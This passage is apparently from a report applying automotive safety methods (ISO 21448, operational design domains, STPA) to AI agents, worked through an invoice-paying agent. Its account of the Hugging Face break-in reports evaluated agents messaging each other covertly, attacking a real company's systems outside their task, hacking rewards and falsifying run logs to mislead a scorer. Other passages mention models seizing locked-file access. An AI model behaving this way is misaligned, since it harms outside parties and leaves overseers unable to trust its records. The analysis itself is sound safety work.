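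The test results help the company choose a fix. If the register returned an error instead of an empty success, the model might detect that its check had failed, and the rate of wrong payments with both conditions present would probably fall. This would not affect the six wrong payments in the second row, because the register returned correct results in those runs. A payment tool that reads the account number itself, and does not pay when it finds none, handles both kinds of failure. It also passes the difficult cases to a person, so the company has to decide who will handle them.

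A fix can create new problems. Conrad and Schildbach's planner kept revising the path while another controller was following it, which risked making the car oscillate. To prevent this, they kept the first 200 milliseconds of each path unchanged, which delays the car's reaction to a sudden obstacle by the same amount. They judged this acceptable because human drivers typically need 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react. If the invoice agent asks the clerk more questions, she may approve less carefully. The company should therefore repeat all four versions of the test after a change and measure how often the clerk has to step in.

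Suppose the agent then makes no wrong payments in 200 runs with both conditions. By the calculation for the first row, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a wrong payment. If the fix is ordinary code that compares two account numbers, engineers can also inspect the code and rely less on the runs. If the fix is a new sentence in the agent's instructions, the runs are the main evidence, and the company has to repeat them when it changes the model.

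## Can a general-purpose agent have an intended functionality?

The company could test its invoice agent because a program could tell a correct payment from a wrong one. The program could do this only because the company had decided what the agent was for. Suppose an employee also has an assistant on her laptop that can view her screen, control the mouse and keyboard, and open any file or website she can. She asks it to book a trip one day, tidy a shared drive the next, and write a small program the day after.

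*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such an assistant a general-purpose agent because its tasks are open-ended and its tools are broadly useful. The paper puts coding assistants such as Claude Code in the same group, along with OpenClaw, the harness from the mailbox incident. By the paper's definition, the invoice agent is domain-specific because it has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need.

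### Why every failure becomes a gap

An insufficiency exists only in relation to a specified function and the conditions in which the function should work. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), the SOTIF model seems well suited to machine learning "within a given operating domain". Changing that domain can change how a failure is classified. The tyre model in Conrad and Schildbach's path planner does not fit an icy road, which is a performance insufficiency under the original ODD. Once they exclude temperatures below 4 °C from the ODD, a skid on ice at 0 °C happens outside it, and the analyst has to ask what allowed the function to run there.

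The rough test for the two kinds of insufficiency does not separate them when nobody has fixed a function. Let $S$ be the set of behaviours that the specification allows. Harmful behaviour inside $S$ points to an insufficiency of specification, and harmful behaviour outside it to a performance insufficiency. If the laptop assistant has no specification, $S$ contains every behaviour, so every harm is a gap in the specification. Suppose the assistant finds two versions of a contract on the shared drive and deletes the newer one. The analyst can give the cause as "no rule to keep the newer version" whether the assistant misread the dates, relied on an old list of files or clicked the wrong button.

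A very broad specification has the opposite effect. If the assistant must "do what the user wants and cause no harm", $S$ contains no harmful behaviour, so every failure is a performance insufficiency. In both cases every failure falls into one category, so the classification no longer helps anyone choose a fix.

Repeating the run with an extra rule doesn't solve the problem, because a rule that forbids one particular mistake will usually prevent it. The repeated run is informative only if somebody could have written the rule beforehand and the rule also prevents other failures. For example, a rule about contracts does little to prevent failures when the assistant books a trip the next day.

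*Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises ISO 21448 for giving guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but referring to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. These can arise because developers do not know what behaviour the surroundings require. The criticism is a little too strong, since Conrad and Schildbach used the standard's methods to discover that their planner left no path for ambulances. But their planner was for German motorways, where traffic law already sets out much of the required behaviour, and no comparable body of rules covers everything an employee might do on a laptop.

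A failure rate also has to be defined for a fixed use. The company can decide that one wrong payment in 100,000 invoices is tolerable, but the laptop assistant's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. Someone who wants summaries will see far less damage than someone who lets it manage servers.

### Who holds the specification

Two organisations usually share the work behind an agent. The model developer trains a language model for no particular use. The deployer, such as the company with the invoice agent, chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and decides which tools and accounts the agent can reach. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers used to build machine-learning components for one environment and could document them from data collection to testing. A deployer who buys a general-purpose model has no such record and little ability to make targeted changes.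 Further training, or fine-tuning, may not give the deployer control either. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that it can have unintended consequences even when the data seem benign.

Suppose the model reads "1.250" on a German invoice as one euro and 25 cents. If the model developer never promised that the model could read German invoices, the error does not violate the developer's specification. The model still has a performance insufficiency relative to the deployer's purpose, and the deployer cannot repair it. The deployer may also have an insufficiency of specification if it chose the model without requiring it to handle German number formats.

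The deployer is therefore the better candidate to hold the specification. It decides which payments are correct, and it can withdraw the agent from tasks the model handles badly. But the model developer knows things that the deployer doesn't, such as which languages and formats were common in training, and should tell the deployer about the model's known limits.

This division is less useful for the laptop assistant. The model developer may also supply the harness, but the employee defines the use with each request. She is in effect her own deployer, without the time or information to do the job. Yue was in the same position in the mailbox incident, where the specification was mostly a single message.

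### An operational design domain for any AI system

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes giving every AI system an operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody can assess the risk of a general model, because it has too many applications. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design under specific requirements, not a generic vehicle for all purposes. Khlaaf would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model.

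The proposed ODD has five basic categories. The table fills them in for the two agents.

| Category | Invoice agent | Laptop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Payment of suppliers | Whatever the employee asks for |
| Users and agents | Employees, the clerk, suppliers | The employee and anyone whose messages or files it opens |
| Vector: the parts and interfaces through which harm can arise | Email, register, payment tool, bank website, model | Every program and website on the laptop |
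| Protected characteristics | Nationality, if the agent questions foreign names more often | Any, for example when it sorts job applications |
| Assets | The company's money and suppliers' bank details | Everything that the employee can access |

The entries for the invoice agent are specific enough to guide a search for hazards but too coarse to capture the triggering conditions found so far, such as a bank response that arrives after the payment tool times out. The company would have to add categories for currencies, invoice formats, response times and context length, and Khlaaf encourages such additions. The entries for the laptop assistant exclude almost nothing. One request can also cross several domains, as when the employee asks the assistant to find a doctor, book the appointment and claim the cost from her insurer.

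Khlaaf's examples show why a fixed use matters. In one, the training data for a skin cancer classifier under-represent some groups, the "trigger event" is the classifier's use on non-white skin, and the result is a missed cancer. This sequence resembles the causal chain in ISO 21448, and the analysis works because the classifier has a definite job, diagnosing skin cancer. Khlaaf had models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion in mind, not agents that act through tools, so the categories cover little of how conditions change during a run.

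### Permission to act, checked during the run

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the ODD while the agent is working, and describes three layers of checks. The user layer compares the agent's plan with the user's intent, the applicable rules and ethical limits before the agent observes anything. The operational layer examines the current state of the world and decides whether the agent may act in it. The functional layer supervises the actions themselves. Each layer guarantees a result only if its assumption holds, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

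Here the ODD is a certified subset of the states the agent might encounter. Its five dimensions are physical conditions, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, rules of authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. The operational layer also sets an "autonomy envelope", made up of a level of autonomy, a list of permitted tools and actions, and the longest stretch of work allowed before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms, and the layer blocks one visit because of a clinical procedure and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.

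For the invoice agent, the company could certify only states in which the payment tool supports the currency and no earlier order for the same invoice is unresolved. The agent would then have stopped after the bank's timeout instead of paying the printer twice. The check only has to detect that the first order's outcome is unknown.

Nobody can certify the states of every website that the laptop assistant might open, so a strict operational layer would block most of what makes it useful. The autonomy envelope is easier to transfer. A company could stop the assistant from deleting files on shared drives, or make it report after twenty steps, without deciding what it is for. The user layer is harder, because it has to check that a plan does exactly what the user intended, and an instruction like "Tidy the shared drive" gives it little to check against. Bensalem and colleagues list translating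 informal intent into something checkable as an open problem.

They also derive a lower limit for the safety of the whole system. If $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their promises, then

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

With invented values of 99%, 99.5% and 99.9%, the system is safe at least 98.4% of the time, because in the worst case the three kinds of failure never coincide and their rates add up to 1.6%. The calculation takes these values as given. For invoices, a company can estimate them by counting wrong payments. For an assistant with no fixed tasks, it would first have to decide which requests belong in the sample. Bensalem and colleagues present a design with illustrative numbers, not results from a working agent.

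### Narrow agents with few tools

A company can also avoid the problem by deploying only agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent security and safety benchmarks and recorded the rules each one gave the agent. They call a rule verifiable if somebody can check it against the agent's actions. An example is a ban on cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken.

| Rules given to the agent | General-purpose agents (55 benchmarks) | Domain-specific agents (25 benchmarks) |
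|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 |
| Goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for all tasks | 0 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that limited tasks and tools make it feasible to list the rules in advance. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because most of the benchmarks for narrow agents lack verifiable rules too. A narrow job makes it possible to write a specification, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has written one. Benchmarks also reflect what interests researchers, so the zero for general-purpose agents does not prove that such rules are impossible for them.

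Software can enforce many of an agent's rules once they exist. Hong and colleagues examined the rules of an airline and retail customer-service benchmark, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, and that 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as validating a tool call before running it. Language models wrote the medical rules, so that part of the result may not reflect what a hospital would require. An automated hazard analysis of the medical assistant produced 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them overlapping, so even a narrow agent can need a long specification.

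A fixed set of rules also lets evaluators measure an agent's performance by counting violations. On the customer-service benchmark, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 52% to 20% when Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The rules stayed the same, so the improvement came from the new model.

This approach suits the invoice agent well because a check in the payment tool can reject an account number that is not in the register. For the laptop assistant, somebody would have to write checkable rules for each request. Hong and colleagues reject both options they see, which are to have a model write the rules or to have users write them. The first would make the company depend on a model's judgement again, and few users would write precise rules.

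*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes a compromise for domain agents, in which the specification is developed during the run. The organisation supplies its rules and documents, and the agent uses them to make a vague request precise. Given the list of contract suppliers, the invoice agent could turn "pay the usual suppliers" into four names. If it wrongly listed six names and paid all six, it would still have met its own specification. An analyst therefore has to treat the specification as the agent's output and check it against the company's documents or the employee's answer. The assistant on the laptop would have to draw on whatever files are there.

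### Safety as a set of constraints

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that the existing definitions already fit driverless cars poorly. ISO 21448 allows for unknown scenarios, but they object that it still assumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before release. That assumption may fail if there are very many hazards and each is very rare. An autonomous car also has to recognise when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), a judgement that engineers used to leave to the driver. A trained model may miss the feature that matters, such as the yellow tape around an emergency scene.

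Their other two objections concern a car's effect on society. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. In many of these cases the car had stopped as a precaution because it could not handle the situation, and nobody showed that anyone was harmed. The law also forbids some behaviour regardless of its effect on the accident rate. A car that rolls through stop signs might cause fewer rear-end collisions, but it would still break traffic law.

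Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting all safety constraints, as shown by a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence). A safety constraint is a limit on risk or other aspects of the system, set by stakeholder requirements. Losses include property damage and harm to society as well as injury, so a mistaken payment would count. Koopman and Widen deliberately leave the operational design domain (ODD) out of the definition of a safety case, because the system has to remain acceptably safe in situations its designers did not expect.

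This definition suits the laptop assistant better than an ODD does. The company could require that the assistant never sends a message the employee has not seen, never spends money without her approval and never deletes a file without keeping a copy. These constraints apply whether the task is booking a trip or tidying a drive, so nobody has to define the assistant's function first. They also make it possible again to tell the two kinds of insufficiency apart. If the assistant deletes the newer contract without keeping a copy, it breaks a written constraint, which is a performance insufficiency. If it moves the contract to a folder that outsiders can read, and no constraint mentions access, the insufficiency is in the specification.

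Constraints do not define a good result. An assistant that books the trip for the wrong month may still satisfy every constraint if the employee approved the purchase. Constraints can also conflict with completing the task, as a ban on changing file permissions would have when DeepSeek-V4 gave itself access to locked files. For the invoice agent, a few constraints would add useful protection, but the company's standing instructions would still be necessary. Koopman and Widen developed the definitions for vehicles and describe them as the start of a discussion, so the definitions are untested for software agents.

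### Can a published behaviour policy serve as the specification?

AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A defender of the SOTIF model could argue that such a document is a specification covering every use of a general-purpose model. This argument works for some failures. If the document requires a model to ask before taking an irreversible step when a request is unclear, a model that deletes files without asking has a performance insufficiency, even if the deployer wrote no such rule.

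These documents are closer to what ISO 21448 calls a driving policy than to an intended functionality. A driving policy is the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions at the vehicle level. It can govern how a car overtakes, but it does not specify whether the car is meant for motorways or how often it may fail. Likewise, a model's behaviour policy cannot contain the company's list of suppliers, the currencies its payment tool supports or the number of wrong payments the company will accept.

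General wording causes another difficulty. Hong and colleagues found benchmarks with instructions to refuse "anything unsafe" that don't define the term, and the benchmarks differ on what common sense requires. In one, the agent must always ask permission before it shares private information, while in another it must judge from the social context whether sharing is suitable. A policy that only required a model to respect privacy would not determine which rule applies. The companies' documents may well be more detailed than these prompts, but each undefined term lets the analyst choose the category after the failure.

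Khlaaf raises a more basic objection, that meeting an intention is a system requirement and not the same as safety. An automated car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, while the matching safety requirement limits how sharply it may force other road users to brake or swerve. A system can satisfy a well-meant requirement and still cause harm, so a developer has to analyse the hazards of the behaviour the policy demands. Telling a model to be helpful, for example, does not determine whose interests should give way when the employee asks it to clear out a drive she shares with colleagues.

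Writing a rule down does not make a model follow it. Feakins and colleagues list prompt instructions as one way to carry out what ISO/PAS 8800 calls "value specification", but consider the method unproven for safety-critical work until it has been tested in the specific setting. A rule that the model ignores still helps an analyst by defining what counts as a failure, but the analyst has to know which rule applied. If the model developer's policy tells the agent to ask first and the deployer's instructions forbid interruptions, the same silent deletion could count as a performance insufficiency under the policy or as an insufficiency of specification in the instructions. If the policy ranks the two, the analyst's record should include that ranking.

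The first entry of a chain record should therefore name the document that defines the intended behaviour, with its version and owner. For the invoice agent, that document is the company's standing instructions in force on the day of the payment. For the laptop assistant, the entry may need to name three documents: the employee's request, her permission settings and the model developer's policy. If no document covers the case, the analyst should write "none" and leave the kind of insufficiency open, because a rule invented after the accident would make any failure look like a gap in the specification.

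## Which agent failures lack a trigger or an insufficiency?

A company can fill in the first entry of a chain record once it has named the document that defines its agent's job. The next two entries, the triggering condition and the functional insufficiency, may still be hard to fill in because ISO 21448 defines each in terms of the other.

Some agent failures seem to have only a trigger or only an insufficiency. An agent may pay the right account in one run and the wrong account in an identical run. It may fail because an employee worded the same request differently. It may also do something forbidden even though it recognised the limits of its task and could have kept to them.

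### Identical runs with different results

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias is what the model gets wrong on average, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

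$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}, \quad\text{where}\quad \text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i$$

and $i$ runs over the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that all its mistakes are inconsistent.

The invoice agent shows how this bears on triggers. Score a payment to the wrong account as 1 and a correct payment as 0. If payment $i$ goes wrong in a share $p_i$ of its runs, the squared bias is $p_i^2$ and the variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which add up to $p_i$. The formula then becomes

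$$\text{error-incoherence} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Suppose the company repeats 100 different payments many times, and 10% of all runs go wrong. If ten payments fail every time and the other ninety never do, the incoherence is 0, and the company can look for what the ten have in common. If every payment fails in 10% of its runs, the incoherence is 0.9, and comparing payments won't help explain the failures. Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks this way, using automated tests in place of payments. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the answers.

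Their tests covered difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about risky AI behaviour. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate. Longer runs therefore made mistakes less consistent but not much more frequent, so length was not a trigger in this comparison.

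Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed as random or became more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of very capable AI will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is still limited because most of it comes from question-answering and the researchers did not investigate what causes the randomness.

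### Triggers that only raise the odds

Randomness alone does not refute the causal model. ISO calls a triggering condition an "initiator" of the system's reaction, but does not require the reaction to follow every time, and it defines risk partly by probability. Most cars cross a wet road without skidding, but the water still helps explain why some skid. Likewise, the two conditions in the invented supplier-register test form a trigger, even though three out of four runs with both conditions ended well.

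The argument fails when the failure rate is the same under all conditions. Suppose an agent pays the wrong account once in 500 payments, whatever the invoice, the wording or the state of the register. Calling "a payment is due" the triggering condition doesn't explain these errors, because every correct payment meets that condition too. The definition arguably allows the model's random choice of a word to count as the triggering condition, since a scene may include the system's own state. But a company that rents its model usually cannot reproduce that choice, and cannot design the agent to avoid it.

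When no trigger can be identified for an agent failure, the accurate entry is "none found", followed by the failure rate. Under a literal reading of ISO 21448, the model would then have no insufficiency either, because no condition activates one. That cannot be right if the agent has sent money to the wrong account. Random hardware failures in ISO 26262 are a better precedent, because engineers control them without expecting a road condition to explain each one. The comparison holds only for a fixed mix of tasks.

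Repetition helps against random errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that an agent usually cannot repeat actions this way, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. But a company can repeat drafts. The harness could have the model draft each payment three times from the same context and send the version that at least two drafts agree on. The results below assume that the drafts err independently and that every wrong draft names the same account.

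| Wrong in a single draft | Wrong after a vote of three |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% |
| 24% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

Voting nearly removes a rare random error but makes a frequent one worse. A company therefore has to measure the error rate for each important condition before it relies on a vote. An average over all payments can hide a situation in which most drafts are wrong.

### Rewording and reordering

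In the experiments on science and general knowledge, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples that came before each question. Some of the variance they measured on the same question therefore comes from different input rather than random word choice, and their figures do not separate the two. An analyst has to separate them, because a changed input can be a triggering condition that a tester can reproduce, while a random choice of words cannot.

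Bellay and colleagues argue that engineers depend on small changes in input causing small changes in output, and that a large reaction to a small change is the worst case for them. In their view, large models lack this stability because they are so sensitive to context, which also lets them cope with new situations. They add that an agent's own rewording can change its decision. It may reject an action that its policy forbids, describe the same action differently a few steps later, and then accept it. Bellay and colleagues give reasons for these effects but no measurements.

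Rewording affected many models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, and the position of an instruction mattered in Wang and colleagues' experiments on compaction, but cosmetic changes to a screen had little effect. Feakins and colleagues report that, in tests with Talk2Drive, the speech recogniser turned the English sentence "I want to leave easily after the event" into Welsh, but GPT-5.2 still chose the script for leaving.

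Such a trigger need not carry meaning. Glare on a camera lens carries none, and ISO lists a lack of robustness to varying sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour. Engineers can deal with glare because it belongs to a class of similar conditions. If a camera fails when the sun is ten degrees above the horizon, it will probably fail at eleven degrees too, and a lens hood helps at both angles. Nobody has a comparable scale for sentences, so a failure on "Settle the printer's bill" does not show whether "Pay what we owe the printer" is safe.

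Some changes of form do belong to classes. A model that misreads "1.250" on one German invoice is likely to misread "3.400" on another, and the position of a rule in a long context is a condition that a tester can vary whatever the rule says. Whether a group of wordings forms a class is a question for an experiment. Suppose the company tries twenty wordings of one request, with 200 runs each, and the agent fails in 5% of runs on average. Chance alone would spread the twenty measured rates with a standard deviation of

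$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the observed spread is about that large, the wording has no visible effect. If it is six points, the wording matters, and the analyst can guess what the bad sentences share, such as putting the amount before the supplier's name. The analyst then needs to test the guess on twenty new sentences. If it predicts which ones fail, the analyst can name the class in the chain record. Otherwise each bad sentence is a separate trigger, and finding one only shows that there are probably others.

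In that case, the remedy must not depend on the wording. Bellay and colleagues suggest restricted languages for an agent's inputs and outputs, which other software can also check. The company could replace free-text requests with a form that has fields for the supplier and the invoice number. The agent would no longer react to phrasing, but employees could no longer make requests that the form does not cover.

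### The break-in at Hugging Face

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not want, such as changing a test instead of repairing the program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a much more serious case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

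The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a program through a specified weakness and retrieves a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because an attacker could not use the specified weakness in that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

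The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Because of this belief, Wijk and colleagues thought the attack served mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI had not built such a check. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task to gain information for the others.

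This account of the motive rests largely on the agents' written reasoning and messages, which may not reveal everything that drove them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 complete run records, far too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that if the model had lied, "we are not confident we would have detected it".

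| Entry | Record for the break-in |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Retrieve the flag through the specified weakness, without contact with other agents. Unknown: what an agent should do when the task is impossible |
| Triggering condition | Potential: the task is impossible, and the agent finds a message board on which others share ways to cheat |
| Element and its insufficiency | Test environment; potential insufficiency of specification: it does not keep the agents apart. Model; neither kind clearly fits |
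| Output insufficiency | The model decides to join an attack that it recognises as outside its task |
| Hazardous behaviour | About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face |
| Condition under which harm follows | The systems belong to a real company and are in use |
| Chance for a person to intervene | Unknown; the attack faded after many runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then |

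The trigger is easier to identify than the insufficiency. Most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack's main phase quickly joined in the attack. Behaviour this uniform is not much like random error. The impossible tasks and the message board remain potential triggering conditions only because nobody has published a repeat of the evaluation with solvable tasks or without the message board.

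A performance insufficiency, in contrast, is a "limitation of the technical capability", and the agents did not fail for lack of capability. A car with a better camera brakes for fewer road signs, whereas agents with better hacking skills would probably have got further into Hugging Face. The rough test used so far wrongly assigns this failure to performance. A system that kept to its task would not have attacked anybody, so the specification does not explain the failure, and the test treats every such failure as a performance insufficiency.

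The weakness may lie in how OpenAI trained the models. Hägele and colleagues split bias further:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term is the distance between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the distance between that objective and what the developers intended. If training rewarded a passing score however the agent obtained it, the objective differed from what the developers intended. ISO 21448 counts requirements that engineers derive later as part of the specification, so an analyst could record this difference as an insufficiency of specification on the model developer's side. This explanation is still a hypothesis. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

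Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious gap of this kind, so their forecast of accident-like failures does not cover reward hacking. They worry that when the training objective is poor, the second term would come to dominate the errors of more capable models. The break-in is closer to the failures they worry about than to the ones they forecast.

### Value alignment as a further kind of insufficiency

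ISO 21448 does not clearly cover such conduct. Its introduction names unexpected behaviour of a decision-making algorithm as a cause of hazardous behaviour, but behaviour can be unexpected to an observer whatever its cause. ISO's table of causes assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to this standard, but it does not widen the definition of "functional insufficiency".

ISO/PAS 8800 goes further and calls for value alignment, which means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and with what people intend it to do. Feakins and colleagues find that the document covers this in only a few short sections. Besides written values, it proposes adversarial testing, robustness testing, ethical frameworks and reward modelling, which trains a model on human judgements of its answers. A company that buys its model can do the testing itself, but reward modelling mostly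 has to be done by the model developer. Feakins and colleagues also note that definitions of value alignment vary, and that a safety argument has to define the term for its own context.

Read literally, the definition would make every failure a failure of alignment, so the causal model could no longer separate one kind of failure from another or help anyone choose a remedy. A car that brakes for a road sign is not doing what people intend, so phantom braking would be a failure of alignment, and so would every wrong payment.

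A narrower category of alignment insufficiency would extend the model. It would cover only cases in which the agent could behave as required, had received the requirement and departed from it anyway. Bellay and colleagues describe a similar distinction in safety work on human error, between unintentional errors and intentional violations of policy through sabotage or deliberate neglect. The refusal to stop in the Talk2Drive test would not yet qualify, because a single attempt does not show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could have chosen the right script. Claude Opus 4.7's attack is a stronger candidate, because the model continued after recognising that the target was a real company, but its prompt had set no boundary for it to violate.

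For the break-in, OpenAI could repeat the evaluation and tell the agents that answering "this task is impossible" earns full marks when it is true. If the cheating stops, the missing rule was an insufficiency of specification in the evaluation. If it continues, OpenAI has to change what the model learned in training and, until then, limit what the agents can access. Neither measure resembles the usual remedy for a performance insufficiency, which is to make the system more capable, so the new category would be justified.

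It would also change how far an analyst can trust the evidence. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their runs, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to mislead the automated scorer, not people. A model that merely misreads an invoice has no such reason to alter a log. When an analyst suspects reward hacking, the evidence for the output insufficiency in the chain record should come from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's statement.

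### Starting from the unsafe action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids some of these problems because it does not begin with a trigger. It treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Safety researchers have recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) stresses that the method finds hazards in systems whose components all work as designed, which ISO 21448 also covers.

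*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the analysis into four stages. The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. The analyst then maps the controllers, which for the invoice agent include the employee, the clerk, the model and the harness. In the third stage, the analyst checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe, as the table does for the model's command to pay an invoice.

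| How a command becomes unsafe | The command to pay an invoice |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The model never pays a valid invoice, and the supplier stops delivering |
| The controller gives it and causes a hazard | The model pays an old account or a disputed bill |
| The timing or order is wrong | The model pays again while the first order is still in progress |
| The duration is wrong | Does not apply to a single payment, but a monthly standing order may run on after the contract ends |

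Mylius points out that the analyst does not look for causes at this stage. The analyst adds a row for the payment to the old account whether the model failed at random, reacted to a phrase or ignored a rule on purpose. In the fourth stage, the analyst considers causes by working out scenarios that lead to each unsafe command. For a random error, the scenario "the model sometimes picks the wrong account" is enough to justify a check in the payment tool.

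Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to agents and illustrate it with a calendar assistant that resolves scheduling conflicts and emails the participants. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The analysis starts with what each person values, such as the user's privacy, and derives a loss from it, here the disclosure of private information. The loss leads to a requirement, which is then turned into an enforceable rule that an email must not contain private information that its recipient should not see. Rules can block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user. Software outside the model enforces them, so they hold regardless of why the model chose the action.

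To check the design, Doshi and colleagues described it in Alloy, a language for formal models. Without the rules, Alloy's analyser quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With them, it found no leaks in any sequence up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The proof covers a simplified model, whereas a real agent also needs somebody to label the appointment as private, and existing tools rarely supply such labels reliably.

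Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in ordinary services. Google judged in hindsight that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also expects that language models could take over a larger part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser* applied STPA to the kind of tool that would do this work and found hazards, such as the tool emailing its report while errors are still unresolved.

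STPA drops the distinction between the two kinds of insufficiency, which a company can use to decide whether to rewrite a rule or replace a model. It also assumes the worst conditions and doesn't calculate failure rates. It records a payment that goes wrong in 24% of runs under a rare coincidence the same way as one that goes wrong once in a million, so a company that has set an acceptable number of wrong payments still has to find the conditions and count the failures.

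The method also works best for agents with few commands. "Pay an invoice" can go wrong in a handful of ways, but a coding agent's "run this command" covers everything a computer can do, so the second row of the table would never be complete. Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with a specific task for a similar reason. Even for a narrow task, the analysis covers only the routes that somebody included in the diagram. An analyst of the ExploitGym evaluation could easily have written down that agents must not communicate with each other, but enforcing that constraint would have required finding the route between them before about 1,200 agents found it.
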